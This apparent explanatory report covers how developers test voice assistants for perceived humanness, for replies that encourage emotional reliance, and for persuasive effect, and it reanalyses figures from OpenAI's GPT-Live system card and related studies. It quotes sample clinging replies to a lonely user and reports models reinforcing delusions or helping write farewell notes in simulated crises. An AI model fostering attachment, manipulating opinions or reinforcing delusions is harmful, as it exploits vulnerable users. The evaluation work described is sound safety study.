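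*Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (Jacka, Peña and colleagues, 2025) better isolated the effect of hesitation. People played an online game in which they took turns naming pictures with a speech agent. For some the agent spoke fluently, and for others it said "uh" or "um" first. Players rated the agent on the Partner Modelling Questionnaire, which scores human-likeness separately from competence and conversational flexibility. Among the 56 people analysed, hesitations made no significant difference to ratings of human-likeness. Ratings of competence fell during the game for the fluent agent and held steady for the hesitant one.

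This result seems to conflict with what Abercrombie and colleagues recount about Google's Duplex, which said "um" and "uh" on phone calls and led some people to believe they were talking to a human. The different settings may explain the conflict. People who get an unexpected phone call can use a stumble to help judge whether the caller is a person, while players in the online game already knew they had a speech agent and heard it say little more than the names of objects. The study was also small, so it could have missed a modest effect.

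People don't always prefer to talk to the voice that sounds more human. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) had listeners choose between synthetic voices and actors playing customer-service staff (*Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*). Listeners picked the synthetic voice as more human in 19% of trials, but as the one they would rather talk to in 36%. They preferred the most popular synthetic voice in 49% of its preference trials, almost as often as they preferred the actors. Faster speech and fewer pauses between clauses helped on both questions, while more variation in pitch helped only with preference.

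With robots, too, people don't always like the most expressive voice best. *EmojiVoice* (2025) compared three robot voices and found that the most expressive one made a better social impression than the neutral one, but people preferred the pleasant one to both. OpenAI's finding that raters preferred GPT-Live to AVM is therefore poor evidence about how human either voice seemed.

Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) collected hundreds of thousands of ratings of synthetic speech for *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, a benchmark from the voice company Hume AI. Naturalness and expressiveness were largely independent in these ratings, so a developer who changes one can't assume the other has changed too.

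### Short delays compared with long ones

In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) varied how long characters took to reply in live spoken conversations. In virtual reality, 54 people talked to nine characters, such as a hotel receptionist and a museum guide, who replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. During the wait, the character stood silently, displayed a loading icon, or made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see...".

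When the character used no thinking gestures or phrases to fill the delay, people felt less engaged and more uncomfortable with the longest delay than with the shortest, and judged the character less competent. 31 of the 54 people chose a character with the shortest delay as their favourite, compared with the 18 expected by chance. The gestures and phrases made replies seem quicker at the two longer delays but did not significantly improve the other ratings.

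The experiment is good evidence that people dislike waiting several seconds, but it can't show whether cutting a delay from one second to a third of a second makes a voice seem more human. The questions after each conversation didn't cover how human the character seemed, and the shortest delay was more than four times GPT-4o's average of 320 milliseconds.

*Wait for It* (2026) varied what a virtual-reality character did during a delay and measured whether it seemed alive. Thinking gestures scored 4.22, silence 3.67 and spoken fillers 3.44. With only 18 participants, the gap between silence and spoken fillers may be chance, but the scores don't support the idea that adding an "um" makes a slow character seem more alive. *Beyond Words* (2026) compared voice assistants with delays of 0, 4.5 and 9 seconds, but the assistants also differed in personality, length of reply and voice quality, so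 the design can't isolate the effect of delay.

Pauses can make a system seem more human. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear You in Silence*, studied ten recorded counselling sessions to see when good listeners stay silent, then built a text chatbot that timed its replies the same way. It answered practical questions at once but waited after a painful admission. In an experiment with 50 people, it scored higher on human-likeness than a chatbot with fixed timing, and people told it more about themselves. A test that only compares fast replies with slow ones would miss this effect, because a two-second silence that seems thoughtful after bad news can seem like a malfunction when someone has just asked for the time.

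### Humanlike wording over several turns

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, combines an automated count of 14 humanlike behaviours in a model's wording with an experiment on people. The behaviours fall into four groups: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, talk of inner states such as feelings, and attempts to build a relationship with the user. Both parts of the study used text, so the results don't cover tone, breath or delay.

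In the automated part, a language model played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four systems, including GPT-4o. Three language models judged the replies, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two of them found it. One judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was also one of the four systems, so it judged some of its own replies. Only two behaviours appeared in more than half of every system's messages: use of "I" and similar pronouns, and validation of the user's feelings or views. Humanlike behaviour was most common in conversations about friendship, so a developer who tested only trip planning would underestimate it.

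To check the simulated users, Ibrahim and colleagues asked crowdworkers to read 290 of the conversations and rate both sides on the Godspeed scale. The simulated users averaged 4.46 out of 5 and the systems under test 3.47, so the simulated users seemed convincingly human. But the ratings don't establish that they behaved like real customers, because the crowdworkers had no conversations with real users for comparison. A simulated user can write believable messages and still give up sooner or confide less than a lonely person would.

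A separate experiment tested whether the behaviours affect real people. The researchers asked 1,101 adults to chat for 10 to 20 minutes with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro instructed to show either many or few of the behaviours. People who used the more humanlike version gave it an average Godspeed score of 4, compared with 3.25 for the other. They also described it in more human terms, as measured by AnthroScore. This is strong evidence that wording alone can change how human a system seems. But the instructions changed all four groups of behaviour together, so we can't tell from this experiment whether talking about feelings had more effect than using the word "I".

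*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) tested wording separately from appearance by varying whether an AI adviser's name, picture and writing style were humanlike or machinelike. Writing style had the largest effect, but the three together explained only 1.6% of the variation in how human the adviser seemed to people. Differences between the people themselves may explain some of the rest.

Given these results, voice developers need to hold the words constant when they test sound. If an expressive voice model also says "I love that!" more often than its predecessor, a higher humanness score could come from the wording.

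### A worked two-by-two experiment

Suppose a developer wants to know how much an expressive voice and a short delay each contribute to perceived humanness. It recruits 400 people and randomly assigns 100 to each of four versions of an assistant that helps plan a weekend trip. All four use the same words. The voice is flat or expressive, and replies come after 3 seconds or 0.3 seconds. Afterwards, everyone rates how human the assistant seemed from 1 to 7. The invented averages are:

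| | Long delay (3 s) | Short delay (0.3 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat voice | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Expressive voice | 3.8 | 4.9 |

The main effect of a feature is its average effect across both settings of the other feature. For the voice, the developer averages each row and subtracts:

(3.8 + 4.9)/2 − (2.8 + 3.1)/2 = 4.35 − 2.95 = 1.4

For the delay, it does the same with the columns:

(3.1 + 4.9)/2 − (2.8 + 3.8)/2 = 4.0 − 3.3 = 0.7

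An expressive voice therefore adds 1.4 points on average, and a short delay adds 0.7. But 0.7 describes neither voice well. A short delay adds 0.3 points to the flat voice and 1.1 to the expressive one. The difference between those two numbers is the interaction:

(4.9 − 3.8) − (3.1 − 2.8) = 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8

If the effects of speed and expressiveness added together, the fast, expressive version would score 4.1, which is the slow, expressive version's 3.8 plus the 0.3 that speed adds to the flat voice. It scores 4.9. A developer who tested delay only with the flat voice would conclude that speed hardly matters, then release an expressive version without knowing how much speed affects it. As a safeguard, slowing the replies would make the expressive voice seem much less human but barely change the flat one.

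The interaction is harder to estimate than the main effects. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the 95% margin of error is about 0.24 points for each main effect and 0.47 for the interaction, so the true interaction could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.3 points. The developer would need four times as many people to estimate the interaction as precisely as the main effects.

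Real experiments have produced quite different patterns. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025), chatbots with a plainly artificial identity scored 1.98 for perceived humanness when they showed little emotional expression and no non-verbal expression. The score was 2.67 with non-verbal expression alone, 3.64 with more emotional expression alone, and 4.49 with both. Non-verbal expression raised the score by 0.69 points when emotional expression was low and by 0.85 when it was high, so the two effects were nearly additive.

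*Alleviating Interview Stress* (2026) tested a robot that held mock job interviews with a supportive or challenging manner and gave active or negative listening signals. Active signals raised people's sense of a social presence from 5.09 to 6.07 when the robot was supportive, but lowered it from 5.61 to 5.02 when the robot was challenging. Because these effects partly cancel out, the average effect of active signals was only about 0.2 points. The interaction between manner and signals only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), so the result needs repeating before anyone designs a product around it.

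### The missing tests of speed and full-duplex speech

No published experiment appears to have run the delay half of this example by changing only the delay in a modern speech-to-speech voice and measuring humanness. None appears to have done the same for full-duplex speech. OpenAI's launch comparisons can't isolate either effect, because AVM and GPT-Live differ in the underlying model as well as in how they take turns.

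Existing benchmarks mostly measure the system rather than how listeners perceive it. *FLEXI* (2025), a benchmark for full-duplex models, covers features including gaps between turns, interruptions and backchannels. A model could do well on all of these without anyone asking listeners whether it seemed human. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) likewise describes existing voice evaluations as narrow, and finds clear gaps in what researchers know about how users perceive full-duplex speech.

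Jiang and colleagues cite several studies in which backchannels such as "hmm" or "yeah" from a voice agent made people feel heard, and *TANDE* (2026) separates spoken backchannels from non-verbal ones in emotional conversations with AI avatars. But backchannels are only one of the things a full-duplex voice can do, and feeling heard is not quite the same as feeling that a person is listening.

Part of the obstacle is practical. *PersonaKit (PK)* (2026) explains that testing how a voice handles interruptions requires live audio, speech detection, changing instructions to the model and precise records of delay, and offers a free platform that combines them. With such a tool, a developer could give one group a full-duplex voice, a second group the same voice with backchannels and interruptions switched off, and a third group the voice with backchannels but no interruptions. Each group would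 hold the same kind of conversation, then answer questions about humanness and mind. Unlike in the trip-planning example, the words could not be identical across groups, because an interruption changes what the user says next. The developer would therefore also need to check the transcripts for differences in humanlike wording.

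## Testing the model's replies for encouragement of emotional reliance

Before launch, developers can also grade transcripts for replies that would encourage emotional reliance. Automated tests of this kind are easy to repeat on every new version of a model. OpenAI has published scores from them for its text models since October 2025 and for its voices since July 2026.

### Deciding which replies are unacceptable

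A grader needs a written policy to grade against. In October 2025, OpenAI published guidance on emotional reliance and described a ChatGPT update that it had worked on with more than 170 mental health experts. Clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment and how ChatGPT should respond to it, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, and OpenAI trained the model to discourage exclusive attachment to itself. Under the guidance, it is fine to enjoy a chat, but becoming attached to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being is a concern.

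In one of OpenAI's sample exchanges, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model thanks them, says it is glad they enjoy the conversation, and explains that it is there to add to the good things other people give them, not to replace those people. The friendly tone matters because a lonely person may feel worse if the model answers their compliment with a lecture.

Suppose Marta, the retired bookkeeper, tells the assistant that she would rather stay in and talk to it than go to her sister's for lunch. The replies "Your sister never listens to you the way I do" and "I'll be lonely without you" would both be unacceptable. The assistant could instead say, for example, that it is good the conversations help, then ask what makes lunch with her sister difficult.

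Many replies are acceptable in one context but not in another. "I'm here whenever you need me" is harmless when Marta is awake at night with toothache, but more troubling just after she has cancelled lunch. A list of forbidden phrases would get one of these cases wrong, so the grader has to see the conversation before the reply.

### Turning replies into a score

The developer then collects prompts, which can be production or synthetic. Production prompts come from real users' conversations, so they show how people talk when they aren't testing anything. The developer needs permission to use them, and they may contain few examples of a rare problem. Synthetic prompts can cover any situation in the policy, but they tend to make the problem obvious. For example, a synthetic user might announce that the assistant is now their only friend, while a real user might just say "nah, not going tonight"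 and keep talking.

A prompt can also include a long conversation history. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the company typically tests its text models on very long conversations in which an earlier model has already behaved badly. In Marta's case, an older model might have told her repeatedly that nobody else understands her, and the new model would have to write the next reply. This is hard because language models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text. The test measures whether the model can break off a bad pattern, but it doesn't measure how often the model would start one.

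Next, the model generates replies, and another language model grades each one against the policy. The not-unsafe score is the share of replies in which the grader finds no forbidden content, so if 82 out of 100 replies pass, the score is 0.82. Every failure counts the same, whether the reply contains a faint hint that Marta needn't bother with lunch or a plea for her never to leave.

A model can get a perfect score by being cold. If it answered every mention of loneliness with "I am a language model and cannot discuss this", it would encourage no attachment, but it would fail many of the people who most need a kind reply. A developer therefore also needs to grade whether each reply is helpful and considerate.

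Grading errors can also make the difference between two models look smaller than it is. For example, a grader might catch 80% of forbidden replies and wrongly fail 5% of acceptable ones. If 12% of an old model's replies and 18% of a new model's are forbidden, the measured failure rates will be 14% and 18.5%. The measured difference is 4.5 points instead of six, even though the grader's error rates are the same for both models. If clinicians graded a sample of the same replies, the developer could estimate these error rates and correct for them.

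Finally, the developer compares the new version's score with its predecessor's on the same prompts. The comparison is more informative than either score alone, because the developer can make almost any model look good or bad by choosing easier or harder prompts.

### From GPT-4o to a standard check

When OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice in 2024, it used software to read its existing text tests aloud to the model, then usually scored only a transcript of the spoken reply. This was a sensible way to check whether a model that refused a typed request would also refuse it in speech, but it imitated conversation poorly because a synthetic voice reading a typed sentence doesn't mumble, cry or trail off.

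OpenAI published its first emotional-reliance scores more than a year later, in the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The 15 August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model scored 0.507 on the new test set, and the 3 October update scored 0.976. OpenAI had launched the August version before the test existed.

The share of failing replies thus fell from 49.3% to 2.4%, a reduction of 95%. The drop is far too large to be an accident of a few prompts, but it probably overstates the improvement in ordinary conversations. OpenAI built the set around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies, which favours a newer model. If a teacher picks questions that one pupil answered badly and gives them to another of equal ability, the second will usually score higher. For the whole update, which covered several kinds of sensitive conversation, OpenAI reported a smaller reduction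 of 65 to 80% in replies that fell short of what it wanted.

In November 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to the baseline safety tests it runs before a launch. The first models tested this way, GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking, both did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the models they replaced, although Instant still did better than the August version of GPT-5. Without a standard check, the company might have assumed that October's improvement had carried over.

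In the same launch, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse on the test set, but early measurements on live traffic showed an improvement with high statistical confidence. Both results could be right, because a model may do better in common situations and worse in extreme ones. A developer therefore can't use a small change on the test set to predict even whether most users will see an improvement or a decline.

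### The GPT-Live voice tests

For GPT-Live, OpenAI built new tests around the ways people use voice. It took the production prompts from recordings that users had agreed to share, after removing personal information, and again concentrated on cases that the existing voice, AVM, had not handled ideally. For the synthetic prompts, it generated text from its safety policies, emphasizing difficult and borderline cases, and converted the text to speech.

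OpenAI compared GPT-Live-1 and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini with the AVM models they replaced. The emotional-reliance scores were:

| Prompts | AVM | GPT-Live-1 | AVM mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Synthetic | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

On synthetic prompts, the larger model's failure rate fell from 28% to 9%, and the mini model's from 28% to 11%. On production prompts, the larger model's failure rate rose from 12% to 18%, and the mini model's stayed at 22%. OpenAI called the larger model's increase a slight regression and said it was not statistically significant.

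These failure rates don't apply to ordinary conversations, because OpenAI chose the prompts to be difficult. They are more useful for comparing categories. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 on production prompts involving illicit behaviour, compared with 0.74 for AVM, and 0.96 on those involving self-harm, compared with 0.89 for AVM. Emotional reliance scores did not show similar gains and were the lowest of the six production scores for both GPT-Live models.

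Part of the reason may be that emotional reliance is harder to recognise. A request for help with a crime is often clear from a single sentence, and the model can decline it. When somebody says they feel better after talking, the model has to judge whether they are just being pleasant or are withdrawing from other people, and then stay kind while encouraging contact with others. Mental health, which calls for similar judgement, also showed no improvement for the larger model on production prompts, where AVM and GPT-Live-1 both scored 0.90.

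During the tests, OpenAI let GPT-Live pass harder work to its reasoning model, as in ChatGPT, so the scores measure the two models together. When OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to outside developers, it explained that they could pair the voice with models and tools of their choice. Those combinations could score differently.

### Whether the fall to 0.82 could be chance

OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts, the margins of error or the statistical test it used. But readers can estimate from the scores how many prompts the test would have needed for the fall to be statistically significant.

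Assume that each model answers its own independent sample of n prompts. The average of the two scores is 0.85, so if the models were really equally good, the standard error of the difference between them would be:

√(2 × 0.85 × 0.15 / n) = √(0.255 / n)

A difference reaches the usual 5% significance level when it is at least 1.96 standard errors. The observed difference is 0.06, so:

0.06 = 1.96 × √(0.255 / n), which gives n ≈ 270

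With fewer than about 270 prompts per model, even a real fall from 0.88 to 0.82 would not be statistically significant. OpenAI rounded the scores to two decimal places, so the actual gap could be as small as 0.05, which would require about 390 prompts per model, or as large as 0.07, which would require about 200.

If OpenAI gave both models the same prompts, as is usual, it could have used a more sensitive test that looks only at the prompts on which the models differed. Suppose that, out of 150 prompts, GPT-Live-1 failed 15 that AVM passed and passed 6 that AVM failed. GPT-Live-1 would then have nine more failures, a difference of six percentage points. By the standard approximation, a 15-to-6 split is right at the 5% significance threshold, so even 150 shared prompts might have been enough for a six-point difference to reach significance. OpenAI's statement suggests a test of a few hundred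 prompts at most, unless it applied a stricter threshold to account for making many comparisons.

The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak reassurance. If each model had answered 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a fall of 16 points to a rise of 4. That range includes a slight improvement, but also a failure rate more than twice as high as before, so the result would not show that the two models were equally good.

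The fall may have been chance. OpenAI made 12 production comparisons, six for each model size, and one or two small declines among that many would be unsurprising even if nothing had got worse. But OpenAI had built the test around AVM's weak points, which should have given GPT-Live-1 an advantage, so chance is a less convincing explanation. It is unclear whether the larger voice got worse, but there is no evidence that it got better with real users' prompts. That is disappointing, because OpenAI had singled out this category for work after its early red-teaming.

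A larger test could settle the question. OpenAI would need about 550 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of six points between independent samples. With 270, it would still miss such a fall about half the time. Grading a few hundred more replies costs little when a language model does it. Finding enough recordings may be harder, because they must show signs of attachment, which are rare, and come from users who agreed to share them.

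The synthetic results would be significant with much less data. The rise from 0.72 to 0.91 would need only about 30 prompts per model, and the mini model's rise to 0.89 about 40. Chance is also unlikely to explain the disagreement between the two sets. The larger model gained 19 points on the synthetic set and lost 6 on the other, and that 25-point gap would be significant with fewer than 40 prompts per model in each set.

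When OpenAI updated the voice to GPT-Live-1.1 in October 2026, it admitted that some safety scores had fallen, according to a press report. A search found no emotional-reliance figures from the system card, so it is unclear whether that score was among those that fell.

### Why production and synthetic prompts disagreed

OpenAI's explanation is that the two sets test different things. The synthetic prompts present clear, deliberately constructed risks, including some that are rare in real use. The production prompts more often have ambiguous context, a longer history and a user who keeps trying to steer the model towards an unsafe reply. OpenAI adds that failures on production prompts can be subtler and less severe, though still important. It concludes that good results on the synthetic prompts show that the safety training carries over to clear risks, but may not translate into good behaviour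 with real users.

This is plausible and fits how people become reliant. Someone who says "you're all I have" gives the model an obvious cue to mention other people, but the same problem is harder to notice in someone who chats cheerfully every evening and mentions in passing that they have left the choir.

OpenAI generated the synthetic prompts from its safety policies and related guidance, which may also have made the new models look better. If it trained GPT-Live on examples from the same documents, the test would resemble the training, and the model could learn to recognise the typical wording of a policy example without learning to recognise reliance. OpenAI did not publish enough about the training to rule this out. It could check by asking people who have never read the policy, such as former heavy users of companion apps, to write a new set of prompts.

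The two tests may also have given the models different kinds of input. OpenAI used the synthetic speech directly as audio input. For the production prompts, it describes transcribing the recordings, then generating and grading the model's reply, but it does not specify whether the model received the original audio or only the transcript. If the model received only the transcript, this test would not have shown whether GPT-Live can respond to a shaky voice. Running the production set once with the recordings and once with the transcripts would show how much the type of input affects the results.

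OpenAI describes the two sets as complementary, and a developer should use both. Synthetic prompts are better for testing whether a model can handle a rare emergency. But the production score deserves more weight for emotional reliance, which tends to develop through ordinary conversation.

### What a transcript leaves out

A grader that reads only the words will pass "You should go to your sister's, I'll be fine" however it is spoken. Spoken brightly, the line encourages Marta to go, but spoken slowly after a sigh, it makes her feel guilty about going. OpenAI doesn't describe grading how GPT-Live's replies sounded in the emotional-reliance tests, so the published scores can't distinguish between the two deliveries.

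Timing can also change what a reply means. If Marta says "Well, I suppose I should get to bed" and the voice immediately asks about her childhood, she may stay another half hour, even though the question looks harmless in a transcript.

Full-duplex speech makes it harder to say what counts as a reply. GPT-Live can murmur "mhmm" while Marta is explaining that she no longer needs her friends. The murmur may only mean that the system is still listening, but she could take it as agreement. A test that collects one complete answer after each prompt will miss it, so a developer would have to run the conversation in real time and grade the whole recording, including the sounds the voice made while the user was speaking.

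Transcribing the user's speech also loses information. A user may be audibly crying while saying "I'm fine", but a grader reading only the transcript has no reason to expect the reply to show concern. The grader might then pass a breezy reply that a listener would find callous, or fail a gentle question about whether something is wrong because it seems intrusive in writing.

A developer can measure how much its grader misses by testing it on recordings designed to fail. It could take 50 acceptable written replies and record each one twice, once in a neutral tone and once in a clinging or wounded one. Listeners who don't know the purpose of the test would rate how much each recording pressured them to keep talking, and an automated grader that accepts audio would score the same recordings. If listeners reliably heard pressure in the clinging or wounded versions but the grader passed them,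 its scores would be too generous. Human listeners could review a sample of real test replies in the same way.

Audio grading introduces its own errors. Listeners differ in what they find warm, and a tone that is friendly in one language may seem intimate in another. An automated grader's scores may also reflect the pitch or accent of a preset voice instead of its manner. A developer should therefore compare results across preset voices before relying on an average.

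### Simulated users

Fixed prompts also can't show where a conversation would have gone, because the user's words are the same whatever the model replies. Simulated users, like those in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, solve this by answering each reply.

The largest recent example is from Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In August 2026, it published results from more than 50,000 conversations, averaging about 20 messages each, between 157 simulated users and 77 variants of AI models. The simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of the behaviours had a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the rest were more exploratory.

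Newer models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82% for older ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, for example by helping to write farewell notes. Transluce could reach the older models only through the developer interface, so it could not test them as most people had used them.

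The method suits comparing versions of a model, because the same simulated person can be used to test each one. Transluce did more to make its tests realistic than a developer could with invented characters alone. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised information about how real users discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude, and it checked its simulated users and judges partly against human labels.

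Transluce studied mental health crises, so its results don't measure emotional reliance. Somebody can depend heavily on a voice without being suicidal or deluded, and a model that handles a crisis well might still encourage someone to rely on it as their only friend. But a developer could adapt the design. A simulated Marta could begin by asking for a recipe, mention her sister in the fourth message, turn down an invitation in the tenth and try to say goodnight in the fifteenth. The judges would check whether the model encouraged her to see people and whether it let her end the conversation.

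Scoring whole conversations would also reveal how small failure rates add up. If each reply has a 1% chance of encouraging reliance, and failures occur independently, the chance of at least one in a conversation with ten replies is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10, or 10%

After 30 such evenings, Marta would have heard 300 replies, and the chance that at least one was a failure would be about 95%. That figure assumes failures are independent, which is unlikely. They may cluster in a few conversations that have already gone wrong, so most users would hear none and some would hear a great many. Scoring single replies can't show which pattern is occurring, and clustering is probably more dangerous.

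OpenAI has adopted simulated users for testing some of its text models. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published in October, has a section on mental health tests with adversarial user simulations, as does its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from later that month. The GPT-Live card of July describes no such test for voice. A voice test would be harder to build because the simulated user would have to speak, hesitate and react to interruptions convincingly. Even then, neither a simulated user nor a tester playing a persona could become attached.

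### Benchmarks that reward a humanlike voice

Safety teams check whether a voice encourages attachment, but other tests reward qualities that may encourage it. OpenAI presented GPT-Live as a way to make talking with AI feel much more like a real conversation, and it promoted GPT-Live-1 to outside developers with benchmarks for turn-taking, pauses, interruptions and backchannels. These benchmarks, like Hume AI's, give a more humanlike voice a better score and deduct nothing if people find it hard to stop listening.

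These benchmarks measure useful things. A voice that interrupts less is easier to use, and one that sounds natural may help a blind person or a language learner a lot. An empathetic reply can help someone in distress. Not every gain in naturalness should count as a loss of safety, especially since a more humanlike sound doesn't always change what people do.

The two kinds of test can't detect a conflict between them. If a developer trained a voice to sound more tender whenever the user seems sad, the empathy score would rise, but the not-unsafe score would stay the same because the transcript would not change. Both teams would report good results, even though users might find the voice much harder to stop talking to.

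Running both tests on the same recordings would help. The developer could have listeners rate the warmth of replies to its emotional-reliance prompts and to ordinary requests, such as for a recipe or a train time. If the new voice is warmer than the old one by about the same amount in both sets, its general manner has changed. If the extra warmth appears mainly when users say they prefer the model to other people, it rewards them for saying so, even if every word complies with the policy.

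## Measuring whether a voice changes people's opinions

To find out whether a voice changes people's opinions, a developer has to measure those opinions, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o voice in 2024. Grading a transcript can reveal manipulative wording, but it can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

### The design, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its voice could win support for a proposed tram line, the topic Marta changed her mind about. The developer asks each participant to rate their support from 0 to 100, and mixes in unrelated questions so that people are less likely to stick to their first answer. A computer then randomly assigns participants to three groups. One group talks to the AI, which argues for the tram, another talks to a person who does the same, and the control group talks to neither. Afterwards, everyone rates their support again.

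If average support rises from 42 to 49 in the AI group and from 42 to 44 in the control group, the persuasive effect is 7 − 2 = 5 points. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in traits the developer didn't measure.

The first rating also makes the result more precise, because people differ from one another far more than they change in ten minutes. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked a control group for the same opinion twice and found a correlation of 0.94 between the answers. At that correlation, adjusting for the first answer removes about 88% of the variation in the second (0.94² ≈ 0.88), so the developer needs only about 12% as many people for the same precision.

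If the control group has no contact, researchers can't tell whether the arguments mattered or whether any conversation would have had the same effect. Frantzi and colleagues had their control group record their views on the topic aloud, so these participants also thought and spoke about it but got no reply. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had the control group chat with an AI about something non-political.

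The human comparison helps the developer interpret the result, since a five-point shift is more worrying if a trained campaigner achieves only three. To learn whether the effect lasts, the developer asks participants for their opinion again weeks later. It should also debrief them by explaining the experiment and offering the other side of the argument. Debriefing them straight after the conversation would prevent it from measuring how long the effect would have lasted, but waiting leaves them for weeks with an opinion that the experiment may have given them.

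Dropout can bias these measurements. If people who dislike being lectured by a machine hang up before answering the second question, the voice will seem more persuasive than it is.

### OpenAI's study of the GPT-4o voice

OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states where three election forecasters all rated the Senate race likely, solid or safe for one party. This presumably reduced the risk of influencing a close election. Participants either listened to a recording of GPT-4o or a human, or had a conversation with one of them. OpenAI measured the effect on hypothetical party preferences.

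The AI clips shifted opinion 78% as much as the human clips, and the AI conversations shifted it 65% as much as the human conversations. OpenAI concluded that the voice was no more persuasive than a person in either format.

These percentages have different baselines, so they don't show that the clips were more persuasive than the conversations. If human clips moved people by 5 points and human conversations by 8, the AI clips would have moved them by 3.9 points and the AI conversations by 5.2. In text, conversation seems to be more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that a typed conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a fixed message the model had written.

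A week later, OpenAI found an effect of 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI clips. The minus sign presumably means that people who heard a clip ended up slightly further from the side it argued for. Both figures are close to zero, though OpenAI didn't explain what they are percentages of.

That would be unusually fast fading. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of GPT-4o's typed conversations remained after a month. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature* on experiments about election candidates, reports that about a third of the effect remained after a month. The GPT-4o voice may have had little effect in the first place, or party preferences may return to where they were faster than opinions on a single policy do. The follow-up may also have been too imprecise to detect a modest effect. The debrief, in which OpenAI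 played people clips supporting the opposite view, can't be the reason because it took place after the follow-up survey.

For text, OpenAI compared articles and chatbots from GPT-4o with articles by professional writers on selected political topics. The AI was not more persuasive overall, but it beat the human writing in three of twelve cases, and OpenAI rated text a slightly higher risk than voice. How worrying the three wins are depends on whether a win meant any higher score or a statistically significant one, which OpenAI didn't specify. If any higher score counted, two equally good persuaders would each win about six of the twelve cases, so three wins suggest the AI was, if anything, weaker. If a win had to be significant at the 5% level, three or more would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, assuming the cases were independent.

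OpenAI asked about political topics in one study and party preferences in the other, so the difference in ratings does not show that GPT-4o persuaded people better in writing than in speech.

### What a ratio of 78% leaves open

OpenAI based its ratings on thresholds it had registered in advance, which is good practice because it stops a company from changing them after seeing the results. But its account of the study doesn't give the thresholds, standard errors or confidence intervals, or describe a control group. Without these details, readers can't tell how strongly the result supports the conclusion.

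Suppose human clips shift party preference by 5.0 points on a 100-point scale and AI clips shift it by 3.9, which is 78% as much. Suppose also that each effect has a standard error of 1.0 and its own control group. Both effects are then clearly real. The difference between them is −1.1 points, and its standard error is:

√(1.0² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.41

The 95% confidence interval for the difference is therefore:

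−1.1 ± 1.96 × 1.41, or about −3.9 to 1.7

The AI could be anywhere from 3.9 points less persuasive than the human to 1.7 points more. Allowing for uncertainty in both effects, the AI's effect could be about 36% to 148% of the human's. If the two groups shared one control group of the same size, the interval for the difference would narrow to about −3.1 to 0.9 points, which still includes zero.

A standard error of 1.0 is plausible for a study of this size. If OpenAI had divided 3,800 people equally among four speaker groups and a control, each group would have had 760. If final ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points after adjustment for people's first answers, the standard error of each effect would be 20 × √(2/760), or about 1.03. To establish that the AI in the example was less persuasive than the human, the developer would need to reduce the standard error to about 0.4, which would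 take more than six times as many people.

A developer that wants to claim its voice is no more persuasive than a person should first decide how large an advantage it would tolerate. If it chose one point, the whole interval would have to fall below one point to support the claim. The example with separate control groups would fail this test because its interval reaches 1.7, even though the AI had the lower score.

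The ratio also doesn't show the size of the effect, which would be trivial at 78% of half a point but could decide an election at 78% of ten points.

### Whether a human is the right comparison

A result of 65% or 78% also depends on which human the AI was up against, and OpenAI didn't describe its speakers. Hackenburg and colleagues show how much this matters. They had five groups of people try to change British participants' views on policy in typed conversations, and compared them with AI systems attempting the same thing. The figures are in points on a 100-point scale, with each group's effect measured against the non-political chat:

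| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

An AI with an effect of six points would have been more persuasive than the ordinary workers but less persuasive than everyone else. A developer could therefore get a more reassuring result just by hiring better speakers for the comparison.

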